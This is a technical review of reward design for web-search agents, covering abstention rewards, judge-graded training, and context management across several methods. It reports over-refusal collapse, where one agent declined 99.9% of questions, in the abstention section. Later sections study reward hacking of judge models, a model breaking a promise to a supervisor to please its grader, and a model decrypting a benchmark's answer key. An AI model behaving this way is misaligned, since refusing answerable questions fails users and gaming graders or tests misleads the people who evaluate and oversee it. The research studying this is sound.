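RLCR barely reduced accuracy and made the model's stated confidence nearly exact on familiar questions, but on unfamiliar ones it was still off by 21 points on average. The correctness-only model was not trained to state its confidence, so a fairer comparison is with a second 7B model trained to predict whether the correctness-only model's answers are right. Those predictions were off by 7 points on familiar questions and 24 on unfamiliar ones, but this approach requires running two models. The RLCR model received all its paragraphs at once, so the experiment did not test whether it could predict when another search would raise its confidence.

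### Search agents that abstain too often

An agent that always says "I don't know" makes no errors, and training can push a model far in this direction. One of Wei and colleagues' baselines learned by imitation to say "I don't know" to questions it had failed in all 256 attempts. It then declined 91.3% of the problems in GSM8K and solved 2.4%, down from 83.0% before this training. The model trained with the three-way reward declined 2.7% and solved 84.6%.

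Search agents have an extra reason to abstain, since refusing at once is much easier than searching several times. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, trained a 7B search agent with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and a fixed amount for refusing. With a refusal reward of 0.05, answering has the higher expected reward whenever the agent has more than a 5% chance of being right, but the agent refused 99.9% of the questions and got none right. With no reward for refusing, it got 49.3% right.

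The collapse into refusal is probably caused by the same magnification that makes a flat search penalty dangerous. Zhang and colleagues used groups of 16 episodes. If 15 are wrong and one is a refusal, the refusal gets an advantage of 3.9, however small its reward. Early in training, an agent can get an above-average reward more easily by refusing than by finding the answer. Once every episode is a refusal, the rewards in each group are equal and give no signal for changing the behavior. Agents that had first imitated 5,000 successful searches by a stronger model did not collapse. With a refusal reward of 0.2, they refused 23.9% of questions.

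Liu and colleagues reward "I don't know" with 0.5 only if no episode in the group is right. In a group of eight where the other seven all attempt an answer, each with probability $p$ of being right, abstaining earns $0.5\,(1-p)^7$ on average, so guessing has the higher expected reward once $p$ exceeds about 15%. Abstaining can reinforce itself, because episodes that abstain can't be right. As more episodes abstain, abstaining is rewarded more often, and the threshold for guessing rises towards 50%.

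To prevent this, BAPO mostly switches the reward off until validation scores level off. After that, it still withholds the reward on questions where at least half the answers in the group differ from one another, which suggests that the model is still exploring. Results for a 3B model, averaged over four multi-hop sets, show that these restrictions are necessary:

| When "I don't know" earns 0.5 | Accuracy | Correct when it answers | Abstained |
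|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 45.1% | 45.1% | 0% |
| Always | 30.6% | 62.4% | 53.1% |
| When no episode is right | 37.8% | 56.0% | 35.2% |
| Same, with BAPO's restrictions | 44.8% | 52.8% | 16.8% |

The full method lost almost no accuracy. To check whether the agents abstained on the right questions, Liu and colleagues gave an agent trained without the abstention reward five attempts at each question. This agent could not answer 76.7% of the questions that the 7B BAPO agent refused, so nearly a quarter of the refusals were on questions that a similarly trained agent could answer.

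Zhang and colleagues set a different refusal reward for each question. They first estimate the success rate $p$ of an agent trained without abstention, and then use

$$r_{\text{refuse}} = 1 - p^{\gamma}$$

where a smaller $\gamma$ encourages the agent to answer. With $\gamma = 0.2$, refusing earns 0.45 on a question with a 5% success rate but only 0.13 on one with a 50% success rate. Answering pays above about 25%. If the agent refuses more often than these estimates imply, the program lowers the reward for refusing, if necessary below zero, and it raises the reward if the agent refuses too rarely.

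When training started from the agent that had imitated searches, this method lowered accuracy from 55.2% to 52.9% but raised the share of given answers that were correct from 55.9% to 66.2%. The agent refused 19.2% of questions. The method was also more accurate than a fixed reward at a similar refusal rate. With $\gamma = 0.25$, the agent refused 22.5% of questions and answered 50.9% correctly, while with a fixed reward of 0.2 it refused 23.9% and answered 48.8% correctly. Without prior imitation, the adjustable reward avoided the collapse, but the agent still lost 3.4 points of accuracy at $\gamma = 0.2$.

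## Long web searches graded by a judge model: DeepDive

Agents such as Search-R1 query a fixed copy of Wikipedia a few times and then give a short answer. *DeepDive* (Lu, Hou and colleagues, 2025) trained an agent that searches the live web and makes about 36 tool calls on a hard question. A judge model checks the answer, because the same person or place can have several valid names. The reward is still all or nothing, even though the starting model answered only about 1% of the main test's questions correctly.

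### Correct answers that exact match rejects

Nearly all the mistakes exact match (EM) makes are rejections of correct answers. In *CLEV* (2025), a study of automatic grading for free-form answers, EM accepted a wrong answer in at most 0.7% of cases but rejected a correct one in 17.0–34.7%. These appear to be shares of all answers; if so, EM rejects an even larger share of the correct ones. A looser comparison, based on the similarity of embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning), accepted wrong answers in 10.7–21.0% of cases on Natural Questions and 17.7–29.7% on HotpotQA.

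*Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) breaks down the failures of exact match (EM) on Natural Questions. In 50.3% of them, the answer had the same meaning as the gold answer but different wording. Another 20.6% involved questions that ask for a list, 15.0% involved answers that were more or less specific than the gold answer, and 14% came from ambiguous questions or wrong gold answers.

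The problem is probably worse on the open web. Many Wikipedia-based datasets take their gold answers from the text that the agent searches, so the agent can often copy the expected wording. A web agent may find the same fact in another spelling, language or unit. Some questions also have many correct answers. *How Correct Is Your Answer?* (2026) gives the example of naming three cities in Europe, where a correct answer may share no words with the gold answer. A judge that only compares the answer with one reference can also fail on such questions.

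### What wrong rejections do to training

Let $\rho^-$ be the share of correct answers that a checker rejects and $\rho^+$ the share of wrong answers that it accepts. If $r^*$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the errors are otherwise random, the average reward $\tilde r$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r^*] = \rho^+ + (1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-)\, r^*$$

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, uses this formula to explain why training can tolerate many errors. Subtracting the group's mean reward removes the constant $\rho^+$. Errors shrink the gap in average reward between right and wrong answers, but right answers still earn more on average as long as the two error rates add up to less than 1. In one of the studies, a 7B model learning mathematics improved from 4.8% to 72.0% even though the program reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions.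 With correct rewards it reached 75.9%.

Rejecting correct answers does more harm when successes are rare, because it leaves more groups in which every episode gets zero reward. Suppose a model answers 5% of attempts correctly and exact match rejects 30% of those answers. The measured success rate falls to 3.5%, and the share of 16-episode groups with at least one rewarded answer falls from 56% to 43%.

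Real rejections also follow patterns. EM rejects the same wording every time, so a model can learn to avoid that wording. The model may only learn to write shorter answers, but Gupta and Joshi also describe one that switched to Chinese because its checker rejected answers in English. Until the model adapts, every wrong rejection penalises the searches that led to the correct answer. When researchers corrected such rejections in a mathematics experiment, the final score rose from 51.8% to 54.5%.

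Judge models tend to make the opposite mistake, accepting wrong answers. In one test on mathematics, a judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones, while a rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of correct ones. A judge can therefore be less accurate than a rule-based checker, although short factual answers should be easier to judge than mathematical expressions.

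### Building hard questions from a knowledge graph

HotpotQA questions usually name the people or things to look up. Lu and colleagues wanted questions that describe them only vaguely, and generated these from two knowledge graphs, which are databases of entities linked by facts:

1. A program starts at one entity and follows five to nine links. It only visits entities with four to eight outgoing links, since very well-connected entities make the answer too easy to guess, and a language model picks the next entity that fits best.
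2. The program collects attributes such as dates and places for every entity on the path. One attribute of the last entity becomes the answer.
3. Gemini 2.5 Pro writes the question and blurs the clues, for example by turning an exact date into a range.
4. GPT-4o, with basic search tools, tries the question four times. If any attempt succeeds, the program discards the question.

This produced 3,250 questions, of which 1,016 went to an imitation stage and 2,234 to reinforcement learning.

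### A strict reward and a penalty for similar queries

An episode $\mathcal{T}$ consists of reasoning steps $c_i$ and tool calls $a_i$, followed by an answer $a_{\text{eos}}$. Its reward is

$$r(\mathcal{T}) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if every step has the correct format and the judge accepts } a_{\text{eos}} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A wrong answer never earns format points, so the agent gains nothing by quickly giving a well-formatted guess. But the rule is hard to satisfy over a long episode. An agent that formats 99% of its steps correctly has a 70% chance of completing 36 steps without a format error. At 95%, the chance falls to 16%.

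The judge's instructions matter as much as the formula. *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents -- Until It Doesn't* (2026) includes a typical prompt for grading search agents. The judge extracts one final answer and decides only whether it matches the gold answer, without trying to solve the question. It allows a small margin of error in numbers and rejects anything ambiguous. Wei and colleagues, whose models learned to abstain, used a stricter prompt that gives 0 to a self-contradictory answer and requires lists to contain exactly the gold items. Such rules stop an agent from naming several candidates in the hope that one is right, a tactic that a cover-match reward would encourage. DeepDive's judge answers only yes or no, while the judge in LexiHorizon, another method for long episodes, gives graded scores.

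Lu and colleagues then add a term to discourage near-duplicate queries. They treat each of an episode's $T$ queries as a set of keywords and average the overlap between all pairs:

$$S(\mathcal{T}) = \frac{1}{T(T-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} \frac{|q_i \cap q_j|}{|q_i \cup q_j|}, \qquad r'(\mathcal{T}) = r(\mathcal{T}) - 0.1\, S(\mathcal{T})$$

Suppose an agent searches for "Britney Spears birthplace", "Britney Spears born" and "Curious fragrance". The first two queries share two of four distinct words, an overlap of 0.5, and the other pairs share none. The average overlap $S$ is therefore 0.17, and a correct answer receives a reward of 0.983 instead of 1.

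GRPO magnifies this small penalty when all the episodes in a group fail, as it does with a small format bonus. The complete reward is no longer binary, so a group without a success still changes the model, and the update favours the failed episode with the most varied queries. An episode with only one query has no pairs to compare and presumably gets no penalty, so the term could also encourage the agent to search less.

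### Training and results

Lu and colleagues first trained two open models, GLM-Z1-9B and QwQ-32B, to imitate 858 successful episodes by Claude 4 Sonnet. They then applied reinforcement learning using GRPO with 16 episodes per question, eight questions per update, no KL penalty and a limit of 51,200 tokens. The published advantage formula subtracts the group's highest reward instead of its mean. This is probably a misprint, since no episode could then have a positive advantage.

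The agent searched with a commercial engine and opened live pages. This is expensive for long episodes. Chen, Faria and colleagues report in *DR Tulu 2* that a single episode can need hundreds of searches. They instead trained their agent on local collections of web pages, which cut the cost of searches from $4,548 to $17.52 without lowering accuracy on the live web.

The main test was BrowseComp, which OpenAI released in April 2025. Steel.dev's *BrowseComp* describes it as 1,266 questions with short answers that are hard to find but easy to check. One asks for a fictional character who sometimes speaks to the audience, once received help from selfless ascetics, and had a television show with fewer than 50 episodes between the 1960s and 1980s. Lu and colleagues also used a Chinese counterpart and two smaller sets, with Llama 3.1 70B as the judge. Accuracy in percent was:

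| Test set | QwQ-32B with browsing tools | DeepDive-32B, imitation only | DeepDive-32B | DeepDive-9B, imitation only | DeepDive-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 1.3 | 9.5 | 15.3 | 5.6 | 6.3 |
| BrowseComp-ZH | 14.5 | 23.0 | 29.7 | 15.7 | 15.1 |
| xbench-DeepSearch | 27.0 | 48.5 | 51.8 | 35.0 | 38.0 |
| SEAL-0 | 4.5 | 23.9 | 25.5 | 15.2 | 12.2 |

Reinforcement learning clearly helped the 32B model. For the 9B model, it raised two scores and lowered two. Lu and colleagues attribute this mixed result to limited reasoning ability or to overfitting on synthetic questions.

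DeepDive tested each part of the reward on 266 BrowseComp questions. Accuracy stayed near 8% throughout training without the format requirement, but rose steadily with it and was about two points higher, a difference of roughly five questions. The similarity penalty reduced tool calls by about 14% and raised accuracy late in training by about 20%, presumably in relative terms. These comparisons don't show whether the agent dropped redundant queries or learned to stop sooner.

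The trained agent still searched too much on some questions. When it tried each question eight times, choosing the most common answer raised accuracy from 12.0% to 18.8%, while choosing the answer that took the fewest tool calls raised it to 24.8%. Long searches were apparently often a sign that the agent was not making progress.

### BrowseComp scores in late 2026

DeepDive's 15.3% was a strong result for an open model in September 2025, when OpenAI's Deep Research scored 51.5%. It is now of historical interest only. Leading scores, mostly from the leaderboard that Steel.dev maintains, are:

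| System | Reported | BrowseComp |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5, several agents | June 2026 | 93.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, four agents | July 2026 | 92.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 91.5% |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 91.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 90.8% |
| AREX-2 | September 2026 | 84.0% |

R&D World (2026) also lists the Mythos 5 result, alongside 88.0% for a single agent. The top score in LLM Reference's *BrowseComp* ranking for 20 November is 92.1%, from Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi. AREX-2 is the most relevant comparison because, with 27 billion parameters, it is close in size to DeepDive-32B.

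It is unknown how much of this progress comes from better rewards, because the newer systems also start from stronger models and search for much longer. AREX-2 can take up to 1,500 turns per question, and Claude Opus 5 could use up to 10 million tokens, with its history compressed whenever it grew too long. High scores can also reflect leaked answers. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that BrowseComp answers were found in papers, blog posts and code repositories, and that in some cases the model recognised the test and decrypted its answer key.

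### Why a binary reward can work on hard questions

A binary reward teaches GRPO nothing about a question that the model always fails. Developers can avoid this by choosing questions of suitable difficulty and by first training the model to imitate successful searches. Lu and colleagues did both, and measured accuracy and tool use after each stage on the 266 questions:

| Training of the 32B model | Accuracy | Tool calls per question |
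|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9% | 1.5 |
| Imitation on HotpotQA | 4.9% | 20.2 |
| Imitation on graph questions | 7.5% | 32.7 |
| The same, then reinforcement learning on HotpotQA | 9.2% | 33.2 |
| The same, then reinforcement learning on graph questions | 12.0% | 36.3 |

Imitation accounts for nearly all of the increase in tool calls and more than half of the gain in accuracy. It also makes a binary reward far more informative, because more groups of episodes include a success. If all questions were equally hard, 19% of 16-episode groups would include a success at the untrained model's 1.3% accuracy on the full test, and 80% would at the 9.5% it reached after imitation. These are upper limits because questions vary in difficulty. The trained agent solved only 37.6% of the 266 questions at least once in eight attempts, compared with the 64% that its average accuracy would predict if all questions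 were equally hard.

Lu and colleagues did not try reinforcement learning without imitation, so their results don't show that imitation was necessary. The TRACE agent was trained without imitation, and GRPO with a nearly binary reward still worked well, although that agent searched a fixed corpus.

The evidence on difficulty is less direct. Reinforcement learning worked better on graph questions than on HotpotQA, as we would expect if the model already solved most HotpotQA questions every time. But the GPT-4o filter removes only easy questions, so it would also keep unanswerable ones, which would give the agent no successes to learn from.

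In another study, annotators working with OpenAI's o3 wrote questions in the style of BrowseComp and discarded any that o3 got wrong, which also limited how hard the questions could be. Reinforcement learning on these questions raised the BrowseComp score by 10.8 points, from 11.4% to 22.2%, compared with 5.8 points for the graph questions. (The paper's text gives the final score as 20.8%.) The new questions also resembled the test more closely, so difficulty may not be the reason for the larger gain. Lu and colleagues do not report how many groups had mixed results for either set of questions. *PivotRL* offers more direct support for the value of mixed results, since its full gain depended on selecting turns on which the model sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed.

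Even after imitation, a binary reward can teach very little. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Repurposing Synthetic Data for Fine-grained Search Agent Supervision*, first trained models on 11,000 recorded searches and then used GRPO on 1,000 synthetic questions. They compared a binary reward with E-GRPO, which gives a wrong answer up to 0.3 for mentioning the entities from which the question was built. BrowseComp accuracy was:

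| Model | Imitation only | Binary reward | Partial credit for entities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 5.7% | 6.3% | 9.3% |
| 30B | 10.8% | 12.3% | 12.9% |

The binary reward raised the 7B model's score by 0.6 points, less than the standard error of about 0.7. Partial credit helped the 7B model much more, probably because it failed every attempt at a question more often than the 30B model did. The 30B model's scores with the two rewards were within a point of each other.

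### How an agent can exploit its judge

Judge errors matter more when correct answers are rare. Suppose a judge accepts every correct answer and 2% of wrong ones. About 2% of the rewarded answers are wrong if the agent is right half the time, but more than a quarter are wrong if it is right only 5% of the time. In a group with no correct answers, a single wrong answer that the judge accepts also gets the same large advantage that a lone correct answer would.

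Occasional mistakes of this kind mostly add noise, but a mistake that the agent can trigger deliberately does much more harm. Agents could also exploit partial credit in search training. For example, an agent trained with E-GRPO might fill its reasoning with names so that some match the listed entities.

The clearest cases of agents getting a judge to accept bad final answers come from mathematics. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which 94% of a model's outputs became "Thought Process:", a phrase that its judge tended to accept as a correct answer. In another experiment, five of ten runs collapsed, mostly because the judge accepted empty answers. Llama 3 70B, a close relative of DeepDive's test judge, accepted meaningless symbols and stock opening phrases about 81% of the time on average. There is no sign that DeepDive learned to exploit its judge in these ways. A prompt that makes the judge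 extract an answer first should block the crudest attempts.

Training the judge to reject known tricks also helps. In one experiment, this cut the average number of wrongly accepted answers per run from 655 to 42 and prevented every collapse. However, a new search still found strings that fooled the improved judge 9–31% of the time. Gupta and Joshi found no studies that measure how checker errors affect the training of agents on long tasks.

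A model may also learn to pursue whatever its grader rewards, instead of exploiting one particular weakness in the grader. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for this in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during reinforcement learning without safety training. They fine-tuned copies of each version on invented documents. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other, the preferences were reversed.

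The models then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. An early version broke the promise 40% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded completion, and 24% when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%. Across 14 coding tests, the models also sided more and more with the grader as training went on, though the strength of the trend varied. None of these tests involved web search, but a search agent whose only reward is a judge's verdict has a similar incentive to learn what the judge will accept.

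## Fitting long episodes into the context window: ReSum and LexiHorizon

The DeepDive agent makes about 36 tool calls on a hard question and has to finish within 51,200 tokens. An agent that needs a hundred calls will often fill its context window before it finds the answer. The program that runs it must then either stop the episode or shorten the history and continue. Shortening the history, which is called context management, loses information. It also complicates training, because the model no longer reads one continuous text from the question to the answer.

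### How quickly the context fills

Suppose the prompt takes $p$ tokens, and each tool call adds $m$ tokens of the model's own writing and $o$ tokens of results. After $T$ calls, the context holds

$$C_T = p + T\,(m + o)$$

tokens. Search-R1 limits both $m$ and $o$ to 500, so four Wikipedia searches add at most 4,000 tokens. Shao, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *FoldAct*, report an average context of only 1,892 tokens for short episodes on a local corpus, although their agent had already compressed part of its history.

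Web episodes have more results, and the results are longer. *LexiHorizon* (Nong, Wen and Liu, 2026) trained one version of its agent to keep its whole history. That version averaged 29.5 calls and ended with about 51,000 tokens in context, or roughly 1,700 per call. An agent in *Traverse* (Ma, Aster and colleagues, 2026) used 231,000 tokens over about 217 turns, or roughly 1,100 per turn. At these rates, an episode of 100 calls would need between 110,000 and 170,000 tokens. *REDSearcher* (Chu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained an agent that averaged 90 to 100 calls, and its episodes often reached 128,000 tokens.

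If the model had to reprocess the whole context before each new call, the total number of tokens processed would grow faster than the context. At 1,000 tokens per call, four calls would mean processing 10,000 tokens, and 100 calls about 5 million. The software avoids most of this by storing intermediate results for every token, but these take up GPU memory in proportion to the length of the context.

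Long episodes also waste time. In the simplest form of training, an update can't begin until every episode in the batch has finished. If 1% of episodes take five times as long as the others, a batch of 512 has a 99.4% chance of containing at least one, so nearly every batch takes five times as long as it would otherwise. Chu and colleagues therefore generate episodes asynchronously, so that fast ones don't have to wait for slow ones. Ma and colleagues do the same, and use 64 of their 96 GPUs to generate episodes.

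The third problem is that an unfinished episode usually gets a reward of 0, as many did in the study by Jayadas and colleagues. If another episode in the group succeeds, GRPO then penalises every search in the unfinished one, even if the next search would have found the answer. Allowing more turns doesn't solve this by itself. In Zhao and colleagues' comparison, a limit of 32 turns instead of four lowered most scores.

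Search agents often fail on BrowseComp by exceeding their context window. In *Lost in the Maze*, Yen, Lee and colleagues (2025) classified the outcomes of several agents and found that this was the main cause of failure for an agent that appends the full text of every result. To use less context, their own framework combines periodic summaries with a search tool that returns only titles and short snippets and a second tool that fetches the most relevant section of a page the model chooses. With this framework, OpenAI's o3 reached 56% on BrowseComp, 8 points more than with the best earlier open-source framework, and made far fewer tool calls.

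### ReSum: summarise and restart

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ReSum*, a method that first appeared in September 2025, examined a 7B agent with a 32,000-token window. The BrowseComp questions it solved mostly fitted into the window, while its failed episodes often exceeded it. This doesn't prove that the window caused the failures, since hard questions take longer and would fail more often even with unlimited room. A better test is to let the agent continue, which ReSum does in a loop:

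1. The agent searches as usual, and the program appends each result to its history.
2. When the history approaches the limit, a separate summary model reads it together with the question and writes a summary.
3. The program deletes the history, and the agent continues from the original question and the summary alone.
4. The loop repeats until the agent answers or has made 60 tool calls. An episode that reaches this limit counts as a failure.

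An episode with $K$ summaries becomes $K+1$ training examples. Each begins with the question and the latest summary, and ends at the next summary or at the answer. A judge model scores only the final answer, as 1 or 0. GRPO compares whole episodes as usual, and every example receives the advantage of its episode. An early search can therefore get credit for an answer given two summaries later.

The update averages over parts, so an episode with three parts counts three times. If one episode in a group of eight finds the answer without a summary and the other seven each fail after two summaries, the success has an advantage of 2.65 and each failure has −0.38. These advantages sum to zero over episodes, but over parts the failures contribute −7.9 and the success only 2.65. The update then mostly pushes probabilities down, much as in the CalibAdv experiments, where wrong episodes were longer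 than right ones.

Wu and colleagues trained three existing search agents on 1,000 questions and tested them on BrowseComp, its Chinese counterpart BrowseComp-ZH, and 103 questions from GAIA. The table gives accuracy in percent. The last column averages all three tests and all three model sizes:

| Training | History at test time | BrowseComp, 3B | BrowseComp, 7B | BrowseComp, 30B | Overall average |
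|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | full | 3.3 | 5.7 | 12.8 | 18.8 |
| None | summaries | 6.8 | 9.0 | 16.0 | 23.3 |
| GRPO with full history | full | 4.2 | 5.8 | 14.3 | 21.0 |
| GRPO with full history | summaries | 8.5 | 8.5 | 15.0 | 25.4 |
| GRPO with summaries | summaries | 9.2 | 12.3 | 18.3 | 27.7 |

Adding summaries without any training helped more than ordinary GRPO did. The abstract reports a further gain of 8.2% from training with summaries, but the published scores imply an average gain of 4.4 points over untrained agents with summaries. Ordinary GRPO achieved about half of that gain, with its agents reaching 25.4% when they received summaries only at test time. The remaining 2.3 points may be partly due to longer episodes, since agents trained with summaries could make 60 calls during training and the others only 40. The longer episodes made each training step take 33% to 69% more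 time.

### LexiHorizon: keep the reasoning, drop old results

In LexiHorizon (October 2026), the agent never restarts. It keeps everything it has written, including every tool call, but only the latest $K = 5$ results. The program replaces each older result with a short marker. If $h$ is the length of a marker, the context after $T$ calls is

$$C_T = p + T\,m + K\,o + (T-K)\,h$$

which still grows with every call, but much more slowly because $m$ and $h$ are small compared with $o$. The model has to write down anything it wants to remember before the result disappears, five calls later.

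Nong and colleagues designed the method for search engines that are sensitive to wording, where a sensible query can fail because it uses the wrong version of a name. An agent may then need many attempts, so the reward pays for persistence. A judge model gives the answer a score $y$ of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. With $N$ tool calls and penalties $P$, the reward is

$$R = 0.9\,y + \min(0.005\,N,\; 0.15)\cdot 0.9\,y - P$$

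and the program also keeps it within fixed limits. The first term is the accuracy reward. The second is an effort bonus, which stops growing after 30 calls and is zero for a wrong answer. The penalties are 0.1 for an answer outside the required box, 0.1 for an invalid tool call, 0.2 for reasoning without a closing tag, and 0.05 for each repetition up to a total of 0.5.

| Answer | Tool calls | Reward before limits and penalties |
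|---|---|---|
| fully correct ($y = 1$) | 10 | 0.945 |
| fully correct | 30 or more | 1.035 |
| mostly correct ($y = 0.75$) | 30 or more | 0.776 |
| wrong ($y = 0$) | any number | 0 |

The bonus is too small to lift a less accurate answer above a more accurate one. But when every answer in a group is fully correct, rescaling the rewards within the group magnifies the bonus, just as it magnifies a small search penalty. The agent can therefore learn to make unnecessary calls on easy questions.

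Nong and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on live web search and then repeated the training with a smaller token limit and with the full results. Besides BrowseComp-ZH, the tests were xbench-DeepSearch and WebWalkerQA, whose questions require moving through websites. Accuracy in percent, averaged over eight attempts per question, was:

| Version | xbench | WebWalkerQA | BrowseComp-ZH | Episodes with a valid answer |
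|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 51.1 | 32.0 | 36.4 | 87.6 |
| Full method, 128K limit | 59.8 | 35.9 | 38.5 | 99.9 |
| 64K limit | 22.8 | 15.6 | 12.8 | 67.0 |
| 128K limit, all results kept | 49.6 | 30.0 | 31.6 | 96.0 |

Both reduced versions did worse than the untrained model on every test, so the training helped only when the larger limit and the shortened history were used together. When the limit was 64K, many episodes reached it early in training. Episode length and tool use then dropped sharply, and the reward fell to nearly zero.

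The 64K limit hurt performance surprisingly badly, given that with old results removed, the context at the end of an episode averaged about 19,000 tokens and was under 29,000 in 95% of episodes. The limit probably also counted the removed results. The agent averaged 54.9 calls, so at 1,700 tokens per call the complete history would be about 95,000 tokens, which is more than 64K but less than 128K. If the limit did count removed results, this comparison tests the effect of allowing longer episodes and gives little evidence about how large a window the model needs.

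The version that kept all results had the same effort bonus but made only 29.5 calls on average, and its reward hardly rose during training. Nong and colleagues suggest that old results interfered with the search. They did not train a version without the bonus, so how much the bonus contributed is unknown. It can't directly explain why the full method averaged well over 30 calls, because calls beyond 30 add nothing to it.

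### REDSearcher: discard everything

The simplest way to make room is to delete the whole history. When the context passes a threshold, REDSearcher (February 2026) removes all the agent's reasoning, tool calls and results, and the agent starts again from the question. This raised the 30B agent's accuracy from 42.1% to 57.4% on BrowseComp and from 49.8% to 58.2% on BrowseComp-ZH.

The gain comes at test time, after GRPO training with a right-or-wrong reward from a judge model. The training itself contributed much less, raising the BrowseComp score from 39.4% to 42.1%.

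Throwing away all the evidence probably helps because it lets the agent make another independent attempt, and it does this only on questions where the first attempt has run long without an answer. A second attempt often succeeds on such questions. In a test by Wu and colleagues, a different 30B agent correctly answered 42.2% of BrowseComp questions on a single attempt and 59.2% at least once in three attempts.

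Nong and colleagues tried similar restarts during training, discarding an attempt once the model had written about 33,000 tokens, up to three times per episode. Compared with the full method, accuracy rose by 1.9 points on BrowseComp-ZH, stayed the same on WebWalkerQA and fell by 2.3 points on xbench. They switched the restarts off for the test, so these results only measure the effect of using them in training.

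### How a final reward can teach a good summary

ReSum uses the final reward to train only the search agent. Wu and colleagues trained the summary model separately to imitate more than 9,000 summaries by GPT-OSS-120B, a larger open-weight model. The reward can therefore only train the agent to collect facts that summarise well and to continue sensibly from a summary.

If the agent writes its own summaries, the reward can also train it to summarize. The signal is weak, because a poor summary gets the same credit as a good one if a later search happens to find the answer. Over many episodes, those whose summaries keep the important facts should succeed more often. But training can only reinforce useful summaries if the model already writes some.

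In *Memento*, Zhang, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested this with an 8B agent that answers questions about whole books. The agent searches the book with a window of at most 20,000 tokens, and only its notes are kept when the window fills up. Within 20 steps of training with reinforcement learning alone, the agent almost never continued into a new window, and its final accuracy was 57.5%. It reached 66.3% when it was first trained to imitate examples with well-placed notes. Imitation alone reached 42.4%, so the agent learned when and how to take notes from the examples but needed the reward to use them well. The reward also included a term for valid notes, which depended on how often the agent wrote them, where it placed them and whether they repeated each other, but not on whether they were useful.

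#### FoldAct: separate losses for summaries and actions

Summaries make up a small part of what an agent writes. Shao and colleagues argue that summaries that account for 10% of the tokens get only about 10% of the training signal, even though a bad summary can ruin the rest of the episode. FoldAct (December 2025) therefore computes one PPO loss for summary tokens and another for all other tokens, each with its own advantages. A summary gets a reward of 0.2 if the agent uses it and the episode succeeds, and −0.2 if the agent writes it before having any information to summarise.

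The bonus still depends only on the final result, so it can't distinguish a summary that kept the decisive fact from one that lost it. A third loss gives more detailed feedback. The program stores the full history and compares the probabilities the model gives to its own words when it reads the summary with those it gives when it reads everything:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{consistency}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid \text{summary}_t)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid \text{full history}_t)\big)\right]$$

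A large difference means that the model would have acted differently with the full text. The loss reduces this difference, but it mainly trains the model to act on the summary it has and does not directly score the summary's contents.

Training a 7B model was stable with this loss, but without it the model began to produce long repetitive text after about 50 steps, and training collapsed at step 173. Exact match on HotpotQA was 29.5% with the loss and 26.7% without it, but the two versions scored almost the same on PopQA. Shao and colleagues did not test the losses separately.

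The consistency loss makes training more stable, but it also takes more time and memory. Training on the full history at every turn took about 80 minutes per step and ran out of memory at more than 441 gigabytes. Using summaries and training on a random half of the turns cut this to 98 seconds and 85 gigabytes. Adding the consistency loss raised these figures to 934 seconds and 406 gigabytes, because the model has to read the full history again.

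#### Traverse: resets that the agent chooses

In Traverse (September 2026), the agent itself decides when to reset its history. After each tool call, the program shows it how many tokens and turns remain. The agent can then call a tool that replaces its history with its own structured memory, and a second tool lets it look up details from that memory. The agent first learned to do this by imitating a stronger model.

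Ma and colleagues then tried reinforcement learning in the same way as ReSum, with the episode's advantage applied to every part. The agent reset later and later and eventually almost never, so more episodes overflowed. Giving each episode the same total weight, however many parts it had, changed the failure but didn't prevent it. Now the agent reset too early and too often, and repeated its searches. The only stable version trained on the last part of each episode and ignored the rest. The scores are accuracy on 185 BrowseComp questions and F1 on WideSearch, whose questions ask for long lists of items:

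| Training | BrowseComp subset | WideSearch |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 60.4 | 63.2 |
| Then reinforcement learning on all parts | 51.7 | 66.2 |
| The same, with equal weight per episode | 57.8 | 59.5 |
| Then reinforcement learning on the last part only | 65.2 | 71.1 |

Ma and colleagues blame poor credit assignment. An agent may succeed only because a late reset removed misleading evidence, but training on all parts of the episode also rewards the searches that collected that evidence.

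Training on the last part never directly rewards the agent for resetting or for what it writes into its memory, because a successful reset always ends an earlier part. It does penalise an agent that fails to reset when it should, because the part in which the context overflows is then the last one. The final reward can therefore teach the agent to avoid overflowing its context, but it must learn to write good memories mostly by imitation.

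Rewarding every part does not always cause a collapse. ReSum avoids one because a rule triggers its summaries, so the agent has no decision to unlearn. The Memento agent also trained stably, even though it chooses when to write notes and its training shares the final advantage across all its windows. But it had a separate reward for valid notes, used at most three windows per episode, and rarely needed more than one by the end of training.

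### What disappears with the dropped text

Nong and colleagues checked whether their agent had written down important evidence before the program removed it. In 55 episodes, a removed result contained valid evidence for the answer, and the agent's reasoning had kept that evidence in 44 of them. All 11 losses occurred among the 32 episodes in this group that had more than 40 calls. They searched only for the final answer and its alternative names, so the check would miss the loss of an intermediate fact.

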